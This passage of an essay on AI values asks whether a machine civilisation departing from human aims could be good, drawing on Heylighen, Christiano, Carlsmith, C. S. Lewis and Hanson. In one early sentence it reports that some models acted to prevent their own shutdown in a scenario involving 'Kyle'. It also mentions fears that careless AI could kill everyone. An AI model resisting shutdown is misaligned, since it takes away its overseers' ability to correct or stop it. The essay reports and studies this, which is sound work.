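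Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that the human case applies to language models. Living things have drives because they must keep themselves going or die. Language models have no such need, since they produce text for other people. On this view, they have no motive of their own to survive or dominate, and they absorb human values from what people have written. The story about Kyle poses a problem for this view, because some models acted to prevent their own shutdown. Heylighen could answer that they were following stories about AI rather than acting on a drive, which is close to what Kutasov and colleagues think happened. But a real person in Kyle's position would face the same threat under either explanation.

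### If our departure was good, would theirs be?

If developers fail and a machine civilisation comes to pursue aims that no human intended, someone might argue that this would be no bad thing, because it was good that people departed from what natural selection favoured. On this view, the machines would relate to us as we relate to selection, so their departure from our aims would be good too.

This argument depends on what "good" means. If it means good by the standards of whoever departs, the argument shows only that the machines would approve of themselves. If it means good by human standards, our departure from selection is very little evidence that the machines' departure from us would be good, so we have to look at what the machines would do. The argument would work if breaking with one's maker were good in itself, but then a child of kind parents who grew up to be a torturer would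 have done something good by departing from their values.

Natural selection also lost nothing when people began to use contraceptives, because it is a process and has no interests. But people could die in a transition to machines, and even someone who admired the civilisation that followed could condemn how it began.

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks which AI systems would be good successors, meaning that we should be happy to hand them the world even if they did not do what we wanted. He rejects the assumption that whatever they choose will be fine because they are like our children. He thinks comparing them to companies would be just as accurate, and an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

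Christiano asks which successors would be good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", asks whether it is right for people alive today to shape the values of the future at all. One essay examines *The Abolition of Man*, in which C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with enough power over human nature to decide the values of all its descendants. Lewis called the few people who would hold this power "the conditioners". Earlier teachers had passed on standards that they accepted for themselves, as old birds teach young ones to fly. The conditioners would recognise no such standards and would treat the young as a poultry-keeper treats chickens, "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". Lewis concluded that only a belief in objective values could keep such rule from being tyranny.

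Carlsmith thinks AI could put some people alive today in a similar position. They could not avoid the problem by leaving an AI's values to nature, because those values have no natural default. If developers are careless, the values may depend on what brought quick profits or prestige, and Yudkowsky expects such systems to kill everyone.

If Lewis is right that there is an objective morality, both our departure and the machines' could be good by the same standard. Carlsmith is less confident than many people in the field that no such morality exists, and wants people to remain able to recognise it if it does. Even then, the machines' departure would be good only if the machines met the standard, not merely because ours was good. To infer that they would meet it, we would need to know that minds tend to discover what is good if they reflect for long enough. Human history is poor evidence for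 that as long as humans are the only judges of it.

If there is no objective morality, people can still judge by their own values. Those values include tolerance and pluralism, as Carlsmith emphasises, so the judgement need not be narrow. The goat farmer's parents wanted a physicist, but they can be happy with the daughter they have because they also want her to live her own life. People might likewise welcome machines that studied the stars, kept their promises and cared about one another, even if the machines had no interest in food or children. The same people could be appalled by machines that covered the galaxy in bottling plants, although both civilisations would have departed from human aims.

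In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want if they knew more and had thought longer. Hubinger found the choice between them close and would probably pick Claude, but remained very worried about future systems.

Part of Lewis's contrast also holds without objective morality. Engineers who train a model to be honest while they lie about its test results impose a standard they don't accept for themselves. Engineers who live by the reasons they teach are more like the old birds. Lewis would probably not have been satisfied, because both groups would still be following their own preferences.

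The title of Hanson's review asks whether all value dies if anything changes. If any departure from present human values made a future worthless, our distant descendants' future would be worthless too, since ten thousand years of selection and cultural change will presumably alter what they want. Most people would not condemn those descendants in advance. They would want to know whether the descendants still had friends and whether they were cruel, and they could ask the same about machines.
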